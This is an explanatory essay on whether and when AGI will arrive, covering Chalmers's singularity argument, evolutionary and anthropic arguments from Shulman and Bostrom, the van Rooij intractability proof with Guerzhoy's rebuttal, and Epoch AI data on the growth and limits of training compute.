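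Chalmers therefore argues that AI is possible and will probably come eventually, but leaves open whether anyone could prevent it. In reply, Prinz (2013) calls superintelligence likely but "not quite inevitable" for this reason. Chalmers reports that cadets and staff at the West Point military academy discussed prevention and agreed that the American government would not try to block human-level AI, because that would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

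The argument for superintelligence needs two further premises: that human-level AI will lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and that this will lead to AI far beyond human ability. The first requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Brain emulation may not, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

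The second relies on I. J. Good's argument that better machines will design better machines. Chalmers points out that this argument needs an increase in intelligence to bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. If each generation is 10 per cent more capable than the one before, the 49th passes 100 times the starting level. If the gains instead shrink from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and keep halving, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chalmers finds the thesis plausible but doesn't prove it, so someone can accept his case for human-level AI and still doubt that superintelligence will follow.

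### How much work did evolution do?

Chalmers also argues from evolution, which produced human-level intelligence without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Shulman and Bostrom quote an older version of the argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it.

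Some writers on AI risk make the stronger claim that evolution's success sets an upper bound on how hard it is to design a mind, since a blind process produced one that works. The bound exists, but it may be too high to be useful for predicting the next century.

Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution's search on computers. They count only animals with nervous systems, assuming that engineers do not have to reinvent the living cell. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, insects have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to allow for all other animals. Simulating the resulting 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The lower figure looks too small, because even their least demanding model, at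 about one operation per neuron per second, gives 10³⁴.

When they wrote, ordinary computers were improving tenfold every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would bring a gain of about 10¹⁵, which, starting from the K computer, would only just reach the bottom of their range.

Engineers could do the same job with far less waste. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, and much of it concerned other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. It keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it gets stuck on designs that a person would recognise as dead ends. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding all this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to choose among these figures. With a reduction of 25 orders of magnitude, the lower estimates would have been within reach of a 2012 supercomputer.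 With a reduction of 5, even the lowest would have been far beyond it, and the highest would still be out of reach after a century of steady progress.

This is a serious problem for anyone who expects to get AGI by rerunning evolution. It matters less to today's developers, who train neural networks by calculating how to change each parameter to reduce the network's errors, instead of making random changes and keeping the ones that help. For them, evolution is mainly a clue to how hard it is to create human-level intelligence. If a blind process could do it on an ordinary planet, it is probably not extraordinarily difficult.

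### Would we notice if evolution had been lucky?

That clue depends on intelligence having been reasonably likely to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom ask how we could tell, and compare two extreme possibilities. In one, human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. In the other, workable designs are so rare that it develops on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Under either possibility, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. In symbols, where E is the observation that intelligence evolved on our own planet:

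P(E | easy to evolve) = P(E | hard to evolve) = 1

Evidence that is equally likely under both hypotheses favours neither. Someone who surveyed only lottery winners would learn nothing about the odds of winning, because every respondent would have won whatever the odds were.

This way of reasoning is disputed. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. God creates 10 people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and 1,000 if it lands tails. You wake up and find you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers who exist. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails. The probability of heads is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 1/100), or 100/101.

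Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence that many observers exist. Before you learn your room number, tails is therefore 100 times as likely as heads. Learning the number exactly cancels this difference, so heads and tails become equally likely.

The Self-Indication Assumption favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because a universe where it does contains far more observers like us. Someone who began by thinking easy and hard evolution equally likely would end up considering easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. Evidence from fossils or biology could hardly ever outweigh this. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to reaching such a strong conclusion about biology with almost no biological evidence. The assumption also implies that anyone who gives some initial probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers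 like them should become certain of it. It would be unwise to rest the case for AGI on a principle with these consequences.

### Evidence that survives the selection effect

The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, among our own ancestors. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the appearance of similar abilities in other lineages therefore still counts as evidence about how easily intelligence evolves.

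The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely simple nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and ravens, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools and deceive one another to protect their stores of food. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without any training. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools. When lineages develop the same ability independently, biologists call it convergent evolution. If getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's intelligence had required extraordinary luck, it would be very surprising for several lineages to have done it.

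The evidence from convergent evolution has important gaps. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and nervous systems may have evolved only once, so luck could have played a large part in their origin. The ancestor may also have had less obvious traits that helped intelligence evolve later. For instance, eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that could never evolve into a human-level mind, much as improving a chess program cannot make it able to practice law.

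There is also a gap between crows and people, since no other living species has reached human-level intelligence. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists possible interpretations: human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, it may be a hard step from the level of a chimpanzee or crow, or the common ancestor may have happened to have a brain that was unusually easy to extend. The absence of rivals is weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks, because the first species to develop technology could prevent others from doing so. People already occupy that niche and have displaced every other hominid.

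A hard step could also be difficult to spot in the record. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a brain with two parts that work together, one easy to evolve and the other hard. At first, a crude substitute does the hard part's job in a narrow range of cases. Then the hard part appears by sheer luck and replaces the substitute, and natural selection continues from there. The easy part would have been evolving normally throughout, which would help to hide the leap.

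The timing of evolution gives some idea of how many such leaps there were. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with an example from the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. The three hardest locks would normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Among the successes, however, all three take about the same time, because anyone who spent longer on them ran out of time. We therefore could not tell a 100-hour lock from one that would normally take a million years. But we can estimate the number of hard locks, because the more there are, the less time successful people tend to have left.

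A hard step in evolution is one that would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within time t is proportional to tⁿ. Suppose Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and intelligence appeared with 1.1 billion years left, or after 80 per cent of the time. Among planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share where it appears at least that early is 0.8ⁿ. This is 21 per cent for 7 hard steps, about 1 per cent for 20, and roughly 1 in 5 billion for 100. Earth's history is therefore consistent with a few hard steps but not with hundreds.

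The calculation limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. A single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would fit the timing. The physicist Brandon Carter used the timing to argue that intelligence is rare. The time evolution typically takes to produce intelligence could be anything from millions of years to far longer than the life of the sun, and there is no obvious reason for it to be close to the life of a planet. If it were very short, we would expect to have appeared much earlier. Since we appeared late, Carter concluded that it is probably very long and that Earth was lucky.

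For AI developers, though, evolutionary luck matters only if it affected the design of the mind. If the improbable event was the origin of the first living cell, intelligence could be extremely rare in the universe and still be fairly easy to engineer, because a computer does not need cells. The same model suggests there was at most one hard step in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. This and the evidence from octopuses and crows make it unlikely that brain design required a long series of improbable inventions. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the Self-Sampling Assumption gives the evolutionary argument mixed and perhaps moderate support.

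The selection effect does not apply to progress in AI, because people would exist even if computers had never been able to translate languages or prove theorems. The abilities of today's systems are therefore better evidence about what engineers can build than the fact that evolution once produced intelligence.

### Dr Ingenia's problem

Today's AI systems learn from data, much of it produced by people. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that this approach cannot reach human-level cognition. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, and so that a program which thinks like a person could exist, but they cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle. They claim that nobody could find such a program in a realistic amount of time.

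The proof concerns intractable problems, in which the number of steps needed for a solution grows so fast with the problem's size that no realistic machine could solve the problem in general. Suppose a computer performs a billion steps per second on a problem of size 100. If the number of steps is the cube of the size, the computer finishes in a thousandth of a second. If the number of steps doubles with each unit of size, it needs about 40 trillion years. Computer scientists call the first kind of growth polynomial and the second exponential, and they treat polynomial growth as manageable.

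Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI under ideal conditions. Her data contain no errors, and she can collect as many examples as she has time for. She can use any machine-learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and a program that would meet her goal is guaranteed to exist. If the problem is intractable even for her, they argue, it must be at least as hard for real engineers with messy data from the internet.

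Each of her examples pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it, b. The examples come from a distribution D, which describes how often each pair occurs. She has to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit K, that behaves appropriately in new situations. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. The program succeeds if:

Pr[A(s) is in Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s, and n is the length of the description of s. A program that picks a behaviour at random has a success rate of |Bₛ|/|B|. For example, if a person might do 2 of 10 possible things, the program succeeds 20 per cent of the time.

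Dr Ingenia's program only has to beat random choice by a small margin, ε(n), which may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², a success rate of 20.01 per cent would be enough. Her method only has to produce such a program with some probability δ(n), which may shrink in the same way. This is an extremely low standard for "human-like", and van Rooij and colleagues chose it so that failure would be more telling.

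### How the proof works

The proof shows that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning quickly could also solve another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, that computer scientists already consider intractable. In Perfect-vs-Chance, each example is a string of n ones and zeros together with a one-bit answer. The solver also gets a size limit k and a promise that exactly one of two cases is true:

- An efficient program of size k or less gets every answer right.
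- No program of size k or less does noticeably better than guessing. Its success rate is at most 1/2 plus a tiny amount that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n.

The solver has to determine which case is true. This can be hard even though the two cases are very different, because a pattern can follow a rule exactly and still look like noise to anyone who doesn't know the rule, as a well-encrypted message does. A 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

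Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a fast learning method, M, solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its one-bit answers as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
3. Run M many times on examples from this instance. Each run produces a candidate program.
4. Test every candidate on fresh examples and keep the most accurate.
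5. If that program clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that no program beats chance.

If a perfect program exists, M has some chance on each run of finding a program that beats guessing, so enough runs will almost certainly produce one. If M succeeds on average once in 1,000 runs, the chance that 5,000 runs all fail is less than 1 per cent. If no program beats chance, none of the candidates will, and the tests will show this. All the steps together take polynomial time, so M would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that problem is intractable, M cannot exist.

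Like nearly all results of this kind, the proof depends on the assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human-like only until someone tests it carefully. They apply the result to separate abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, as well as to the mind as a whole. They also reject building a mind one part at a time, because if engineers could model each part quickly and combine the parts quickly, they would have a fast method for the whole, which the theorem rules out. For the same reason, they deny that current methods will inevitably lead to AGI.

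### Human behaviour is not an arbitrary puzzle

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that the proof uses the letter D for two different things. D begins as the distribution of human behaviour, but by step 2 it can be any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw examples. M therefore has to work for every such distribution, including ones that have nothing to do with people. A method that learned human behaviour perfectly might fail on those other distributions without contradiction.

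Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues actually proved that no fast method can learn every pattern a short, efficient program could produce. Computer scientists have known roughly as much since the 1980s. To reach the conclusion in their abstract, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is among the patterns no fast method can learn.

He illustrates the problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet pictures", every step of the proof stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify the pictures is intractable. Yet in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network that classified them well.

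A defender of the proof could answer that ImageNet is one task of fixed size, while intractability concerns how difficulty grows as problems get larger. Guerzhoy's second example avoids this objection. The task is to say whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. This is easy to learn for images of any size, yet the proof would apply to it too.

Intractability describes a problem's worst cases, and many of its other cases can be easy. Guerzhoy's example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can be set so that they satisfy every condition in a list. A condition might be "A is true or B is false or C is true". No one knows a fast method that works for every such list. But if each condition mentions no more than two variables, a computer can solve even very long lists quickly. SAT being hard in general doesn't show that a particular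 list is hard. To show that, someone would have to examine the list itself.

Human behaviour has a lot of structure that could make it easier to learn. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow grammar. Photographs contain edges, surfaces and objects rather than random dots. A learner can use this structure if it has suitable inductive biases. The 2012 network was built to detect the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which suits photographs because a cat's ear looks much the same in any corner. This design would not help with a collection of arbitrary puzzles.

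The No Free Lunch theorems show that, averaged over all possible problems, no learning method is better than any other. Every successful learner therefore depends on a good match between its biases and the problem. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues does not establish whether such a match is possible for human-level cognition, because it treats every pattern alike.

Guerzhoy's objection also undermines the claim that real engineers must face a harder problem than Dr Ingenia's. Van Rooij and colleagues made her task easier by giving her perfect data and a low standard, but harder by requiring her method to work on every distribution. Nobody has shown which change matters more, so the theorem does not set a minimum difficulty for the real task.

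### Could someone repair the proof?

One way to repair the proof would be to find a human behaviour that cannot be learned from examples. People can follow complicated procedures with pen and paper, including ones designed to hide any pattern. For instance, someone could encrypt messages with a secret random key, and no learner without the key could predict the result. Guerzhoy replies that this would be an uninteresting failure, since another person without the key could not predict it either. If the procedure is public, the problem could become easy, because the data may include the intermediate steps or even a program that the AI can run.

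Another approach would be to define human-like behaviour precisely enough to prove something about it, but nobody has come close to doing this. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that machine learning can produce AGI, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published their proof, has since accepted his reply. A later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), sorts well-known arguments against language models by the kind of limit they claim. Many of them amount to the claim that models could represent human-level language but could not learn it from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy finds that even the arguments precise enough to state mathematically are far from being proved.

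Van Rooij and Guest have continued to present the result as established. Their more recent work again calls near-term AI systems decoys and says that careful tests, or even common-sense questions, can expose them. They do not appear to have answered Guerzhoy directly. According to Radboud University, where both work, they also argue against using AI models to explain the mind by comparing the models to tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before they knew what caused them, but which do not explain the tides. This is a good reason not to treat a language model as a theory of the mind. It is a much weaker reason to think AGI is out of reach, because sailors could rely on the tables without any theory of the tides.

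AGI also doesn't have to be human-like in the way that van Rooij and colleagues require. They could be right that AI systems will always behave differently from people under close examination, but AGI only has to do cognitive work at least as well as people, and it may do so by quite different means. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 runs to millions of lines of code, far more than any human mathematician would write, but it settled a question that had been open since 1859.

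### If learning a mind is intractable, how did evolution manage it?

Guerzhoy argues that evolution poses a problem for anyone who believes the impossibility claim. Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that use human-level language. Suppose that no physical process can produce such creatures in a manageable number of steps, assuming that the hardest NP problems have no fast solution. Then either the assumption about NP problems is wrong, or an exponentially unlikely event took place on Earth, perhaps hidden from us by a selection effect. He thinks it is more reasonable to doubt the assumption.

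He dismisses the unlikely event too quickly. Shulman and Bostrom show that people would find themselves on a planet where it had happened, however small the odds were, so its improbability alone does not rule it out. But evidence from other animals and from the timing of evolution limits where it could have occurred. Someone who believes that learning a mind is intractable would have to place the event at the origin of neurons, in some hidden feature of an early brain, or in a single leap after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. It is simpler to accept Guerzhoy's original objection that the theorem does not apply to human cognition.

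Children also pose a problem for the impossibility claim. They learn to behave like humans from far less data than a language model uses, so at least one kind of learner has the right biases for the task. Evolution produced those biases, but we do not know how much luck that took. Developers have to find their own, and they have already found biases that work for images, language and much of mathematics.

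## Growth in computing power and how long it can last

Developers have made AI systems more capable largely by training them with more computing power, so many forecasts of AGI begin with the growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which the research group updated in November 2026, gives these rates:

| Quantity | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train the largest language models, since 2020 | 5× |
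| Cost of training them | 3.5× |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips, since 2023 | 1.49× |

These rates are consistent, since a developer who spends 3.5 times as much on chips that do 1.49 times as much computation per dollar gets 5.2 times the compute. At a growth rate of 5 times a year, training compute doubles about every five months and grows 10,000-fold in less than six years.

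Training compute has grown twice as fast as the supply of new chips. This cannot continue forever, because nobody can train a model on more chips than exist. How long it lasts depends on how much of the world's computing capacity the leading labs already use, and on how much more money, electricity and equipment they can get.

### How researchers fit the trends

If a quantity grows by the same percentage every year, its logarithm rises in a straight line:

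log₁₀ C = a + b × t

Here C is training compute, t is time in years, a is a constant, and 10ᵇ is the yearly growth factor. A slope b of 0.7 means growth of about 5 times a year. In 2024 Epoch AI fitted lines like this to the models that had ranked among the ten largest when they came out. To measure the uncertainty, it refitted the line to 1,000 random samples from its list of models, allowing repeats. Epoch AI's current estimate is growth of 5 times a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6.

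An interval like this doesn't account for the choices researchers make before fitting the line. The 2024 data gave growth of 5.3 times a year for the whole period from 2010. Allowing the line to bend around 2018 cut the recent rate to 4.2, and including two unusual Go-playing systems cut it to 3.3. Someone working in mid-2020 could have estimated 3.2 from all notable models or 6.9 from only the largest. Over five years, the lower rate gives growth of about 340 times and the higher about 15,600 times.

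Data on the largest models have also become scarce. Leading labs rarely disclose how much compute they use, and Epoch AI has had little information about closed models since early 2025. The largest training run it lists is still xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the trend has continued, the largest run should now be about eight times that size. Such a run may well have taken place, but there is no public estimate to confirm it.

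The trend is also less smooth than a fitted line suggests. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training. But final training runs don't include the experiments that lead up to them, and OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

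Chip sales are easier to track because the sellers publish accounts. Epoch AI estimated performance per dollar by dividing the combined performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. Over twelve quarters, it found growth of 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66. Growth was only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Twelve quarters is a short record for such uneven growth, but the rate is similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 of 2016, which also works out at about 49 per cent a year. Both calculations use the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real workloads seldom reach.

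Growth in new computing capacity has already slowed once, from about 6 times a year in 2023 to 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect only a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

### How long the labs can outgrow the chip supply

A lab's computing power can grow faster than the world's chip supply if the lab takes a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million of them and Anthropic probably more than 1 million. Even with xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta included, the five leading developers probably used less than half the total, which left room for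 their share to grow. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but it rented much of that to cloud customers or used it for other products.

Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity every year, while the world triples its own. Each year their share rises by a third:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The labs' share would double to about 40 per cent in two and a half years and pass 80 per cent in just under five. It would exceed 100 per cent after about five and a half years, so the labs' growth has to fall to the world's rate before then.

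The timing depends heavily on the growth rates. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, but if chip sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too. The two labs' share would then double in about 18 months and reach 80 per cent in three years. If four or five labs were growing this fast instead of two, their combined share would reach that level sooner.

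Labs can increase training compute by moving chips from other uses. In 2025 Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, even if growth in total compute slowed. But a lab can do this only once, and it leaves fewer chips for experiments and customers.

Many of the world's remaining chips are also unavailable, because other companies have reserved them under long contracts. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. By May, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 per cent since the start of the year.

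### What it would cost to keep quadrupling

Once the leading labs use most of the world's AI chips, they can quadruple their compute only if the world quadruples its own. Chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year for the same money, so capital expenditure, which here means spending on chips and data centres, has to grow by 4 ÷ 1.49, or about 2.7 times a year. Epoch AI expects this spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, and taking world output as about $120 trillion, the bill would be:

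| Year | Capital expenditure | Share of today's world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | 0.8% |
| 2028 | $2.7 trillion | 2% |
| 2029 | $7 trillion | 6% |
| 2030 | $19 trillion | 16% |

World investment in everything from houses to power stations is roughly a quarter of world output, so by 2030 AI would need the equivalent of more than half of that investment. Faster or slower improvement in chips would not change this conclusion much. The cost in 2030 would be $14 trillion at one end of Epoch AI's interval and $25 trillion at the other.

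Epoch AI concludes that growth like this would be possible only if AI began to speed up the economy dramatically. Anyone who extends the present trend into the 2030s to show that AI will transform the economy is assuming much of the conclusion, because the trend can last that long only if the transformation has already started.

Spending at the largest cloud companies has been growing by about 70 per cent a year. Combined with the improvement in chips, this makes computing power grow 2.5 times a year, which matches the growth in chip sales. Even at this slower rate of 70 per cent, spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would reach nearly $5 trillion in 2030.

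If spending stopped growing, computing power would still increase, because the same budget would buy better chips each year and these would add to the old ones, but growth would be much slower. Vladimir Nesov, in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), calculated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing by a factor of 3.55 a year, and that a system on this trend would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He considered the first figure barely plausible and the second out of reach unless AI had passed important thresholds by then. With flat budgets, growth would fall to a factor of 1.4 a year, and it would take until about 2050 to repeat the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028. At Epoch AI's more recent rate of 1.49 a year, an increase of that size would take 19 years.

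One reader replied that chip designers would have to cut their large profit margins if demand stopped growing, which would make compute cheaper. Nesov answered that even eliminating those margins would save less than three years. Another reader expected AI progress to slow visibly only two or three years after growth in compute did, because developers need time to learn how to use the chips they already have.

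### Will investors keep paying?

Companies and investors have so far kept funding the growth in computing power. The largest cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that this still would not buy enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors provided for Anthropic's data centres and chips, much of it early in 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped. Broadcom and Google, which profit when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips, promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without that protection, but at 8.5 per cent interest, compared with 5.75 per cent on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI infers from this that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

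That is good evidence for sums in the tens of billions, but weak evidence for the trillions that the trend would soon need. Broadcom and Google can guarantee a few deals of this size, but not an unlimited number. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported that five of the largest technology companies were on course, by the third quarter of 2026, to spend more on capital projects than their operations brought in, so they increasingly depend on outside money. The International Energy Agency (IEA) makes the same point in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* and warns that growth will now be sensitive to market sentiment. A few disappointing years could therefore slow the growth in compute without any law or treaty.

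### Why very long training runs stop paying

Developers have also got more compute by training for longer. Since 2020, training time for the largest language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods and may overtake one who started earlier.

A short calculation shows where the limit comes from. Suppose that a run has to end on a fixed date, and that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g. A run of length L has to start L years before the end, with the technology of that time, so what it achieves is proportional to:

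L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve by a factor of 3 a year and chips by a factor of 1.35, or about 4 together, which makes g about 1.4. The best length is therefore about 0.7 years, or 8.6 months.

On current trends, the longest training runs will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then slow from a factor of 5 a year to about 3.6. Labs could make up the difference by using more chips, but they would then use up their remaining share of the world's supply sooner.

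### Buildings, electricity and memory

Large computing projects take longer than small ones. A lab can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once and buy up to $1 billion worth in about six months. A data centre that costs tens of billions takes two or three years. At around $300 billion, the industry would need new chip factories, which take four or five years. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors would pay for one stage and wait to see the returns before paying for the next. It estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI was then on course to have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, and the delays would push this back to about 2035.

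Events since then have favoured the labs. Lenders financed Anthropic's data centres before they were built, on the strength of future rent. OpenAI plans to triple its spending on compute in 2026, whereas the 2025 analysis assumed growth of 2.2 times a year. Developers can now build a gigawatt data centre in about two years, and the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. But the longest delays in the 2025 analysis come from building new chip factories, and spending has only recently become large enough for those delays to matter.

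Electricity is another limit. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, after tripling in each of the previous two years. Another four years of tripling would bring them to about 154 gigawatts, more than the roughly 120 gigawatts that all the world's data centres have today. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects another 120 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, three quarters of it for AI. These figures come from Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, which also reports that new transmission lines can take three to five times as long to build as renewable power plants.

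Planned data centres in Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas would need far more power than the grids there can now supply, and the IEA does not expect developers to build them all. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency expects another $4 trillion of investment associated with data centres by 2030, or $800 billion a year if spread over 2026 to 2030. Quadrupling compute every year would cost about $30 trillion between 2027 and 2030 alone.

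Projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts, including power plants, batteries and data centres, are waiting for a grid connection. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that new grid technology and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of them connect in the near term. Some data-centre owners are installing their own gas turbines instead, but turbines are scarce.

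Chipmakers also face shortages. An AI chip needs stacks of very fast memory next to its processor, and joining the two, a step called advanced packaging, takes specialised equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and memory held back production in 2025, not the processors themselves. Memory now makes up 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. The IEA expects shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment to persist for years, and has lowered its forecast of electricity use because of them.

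These shortages slow the growth of computing power but do not cap it, because companies can build more factories and power lines if they expect demand for the output. The 93 large AI sites that the IEA tracks grew from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years, and they will reach about 50 if their owners finish them. Much of the next two years' growth is therefore already under construction.

### How a slowdown in compute would affect AI's abilities

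From 2019 to 2025 the 50 per cent time horizon of AI agents on software tasks doubled about every seven months. Compute grew exponentially over the same years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of how the two are connected, so that they could estimate what a slowdown in compute would do. It has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

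dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms. The product A × C is called effective compute. In the first equation, the time horizon depends only on effective compute. In the second, better algorithms come from experiments, which use an amount of compute E. The exponent λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

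If E grows at a steady rate, A soon settles into growing at λ/β times that rate. More compute therefore helps twice, by making training runs larger and by paying for the experiments that improve algorithms. If training and experiments keep the same shares of a lab's compute, the result is:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Growth here is measured on a logarithmic scale, so slowing from a fourfold increase each year to a twofold increase halves it. γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent and the algorithms stay the same. Since time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates, γ must have been roughly constant. If it remains constant, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon.

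Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37 per cent. A straight line fitted the data well, though the trend levelled off somewhat among the largest models. The researchers acknowledge that two families are not much evidence, and they inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

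The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI agents then reach a 50 per cent success rate in 2033 on tasks that take a person a month, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. For an 80 per cent success rate on such tasks, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the improvement has to come after the slowdown. If the levelling off in the data is real, the delays grow, and a 50 per cent success rate on week-long tasks would come seven years late instead of two.

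The forecast assumes that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits the search for better algorithms. This rules out what Whitfill and colleagues call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. In their model, a million automated researchers would make no difference without more chips for experiments.

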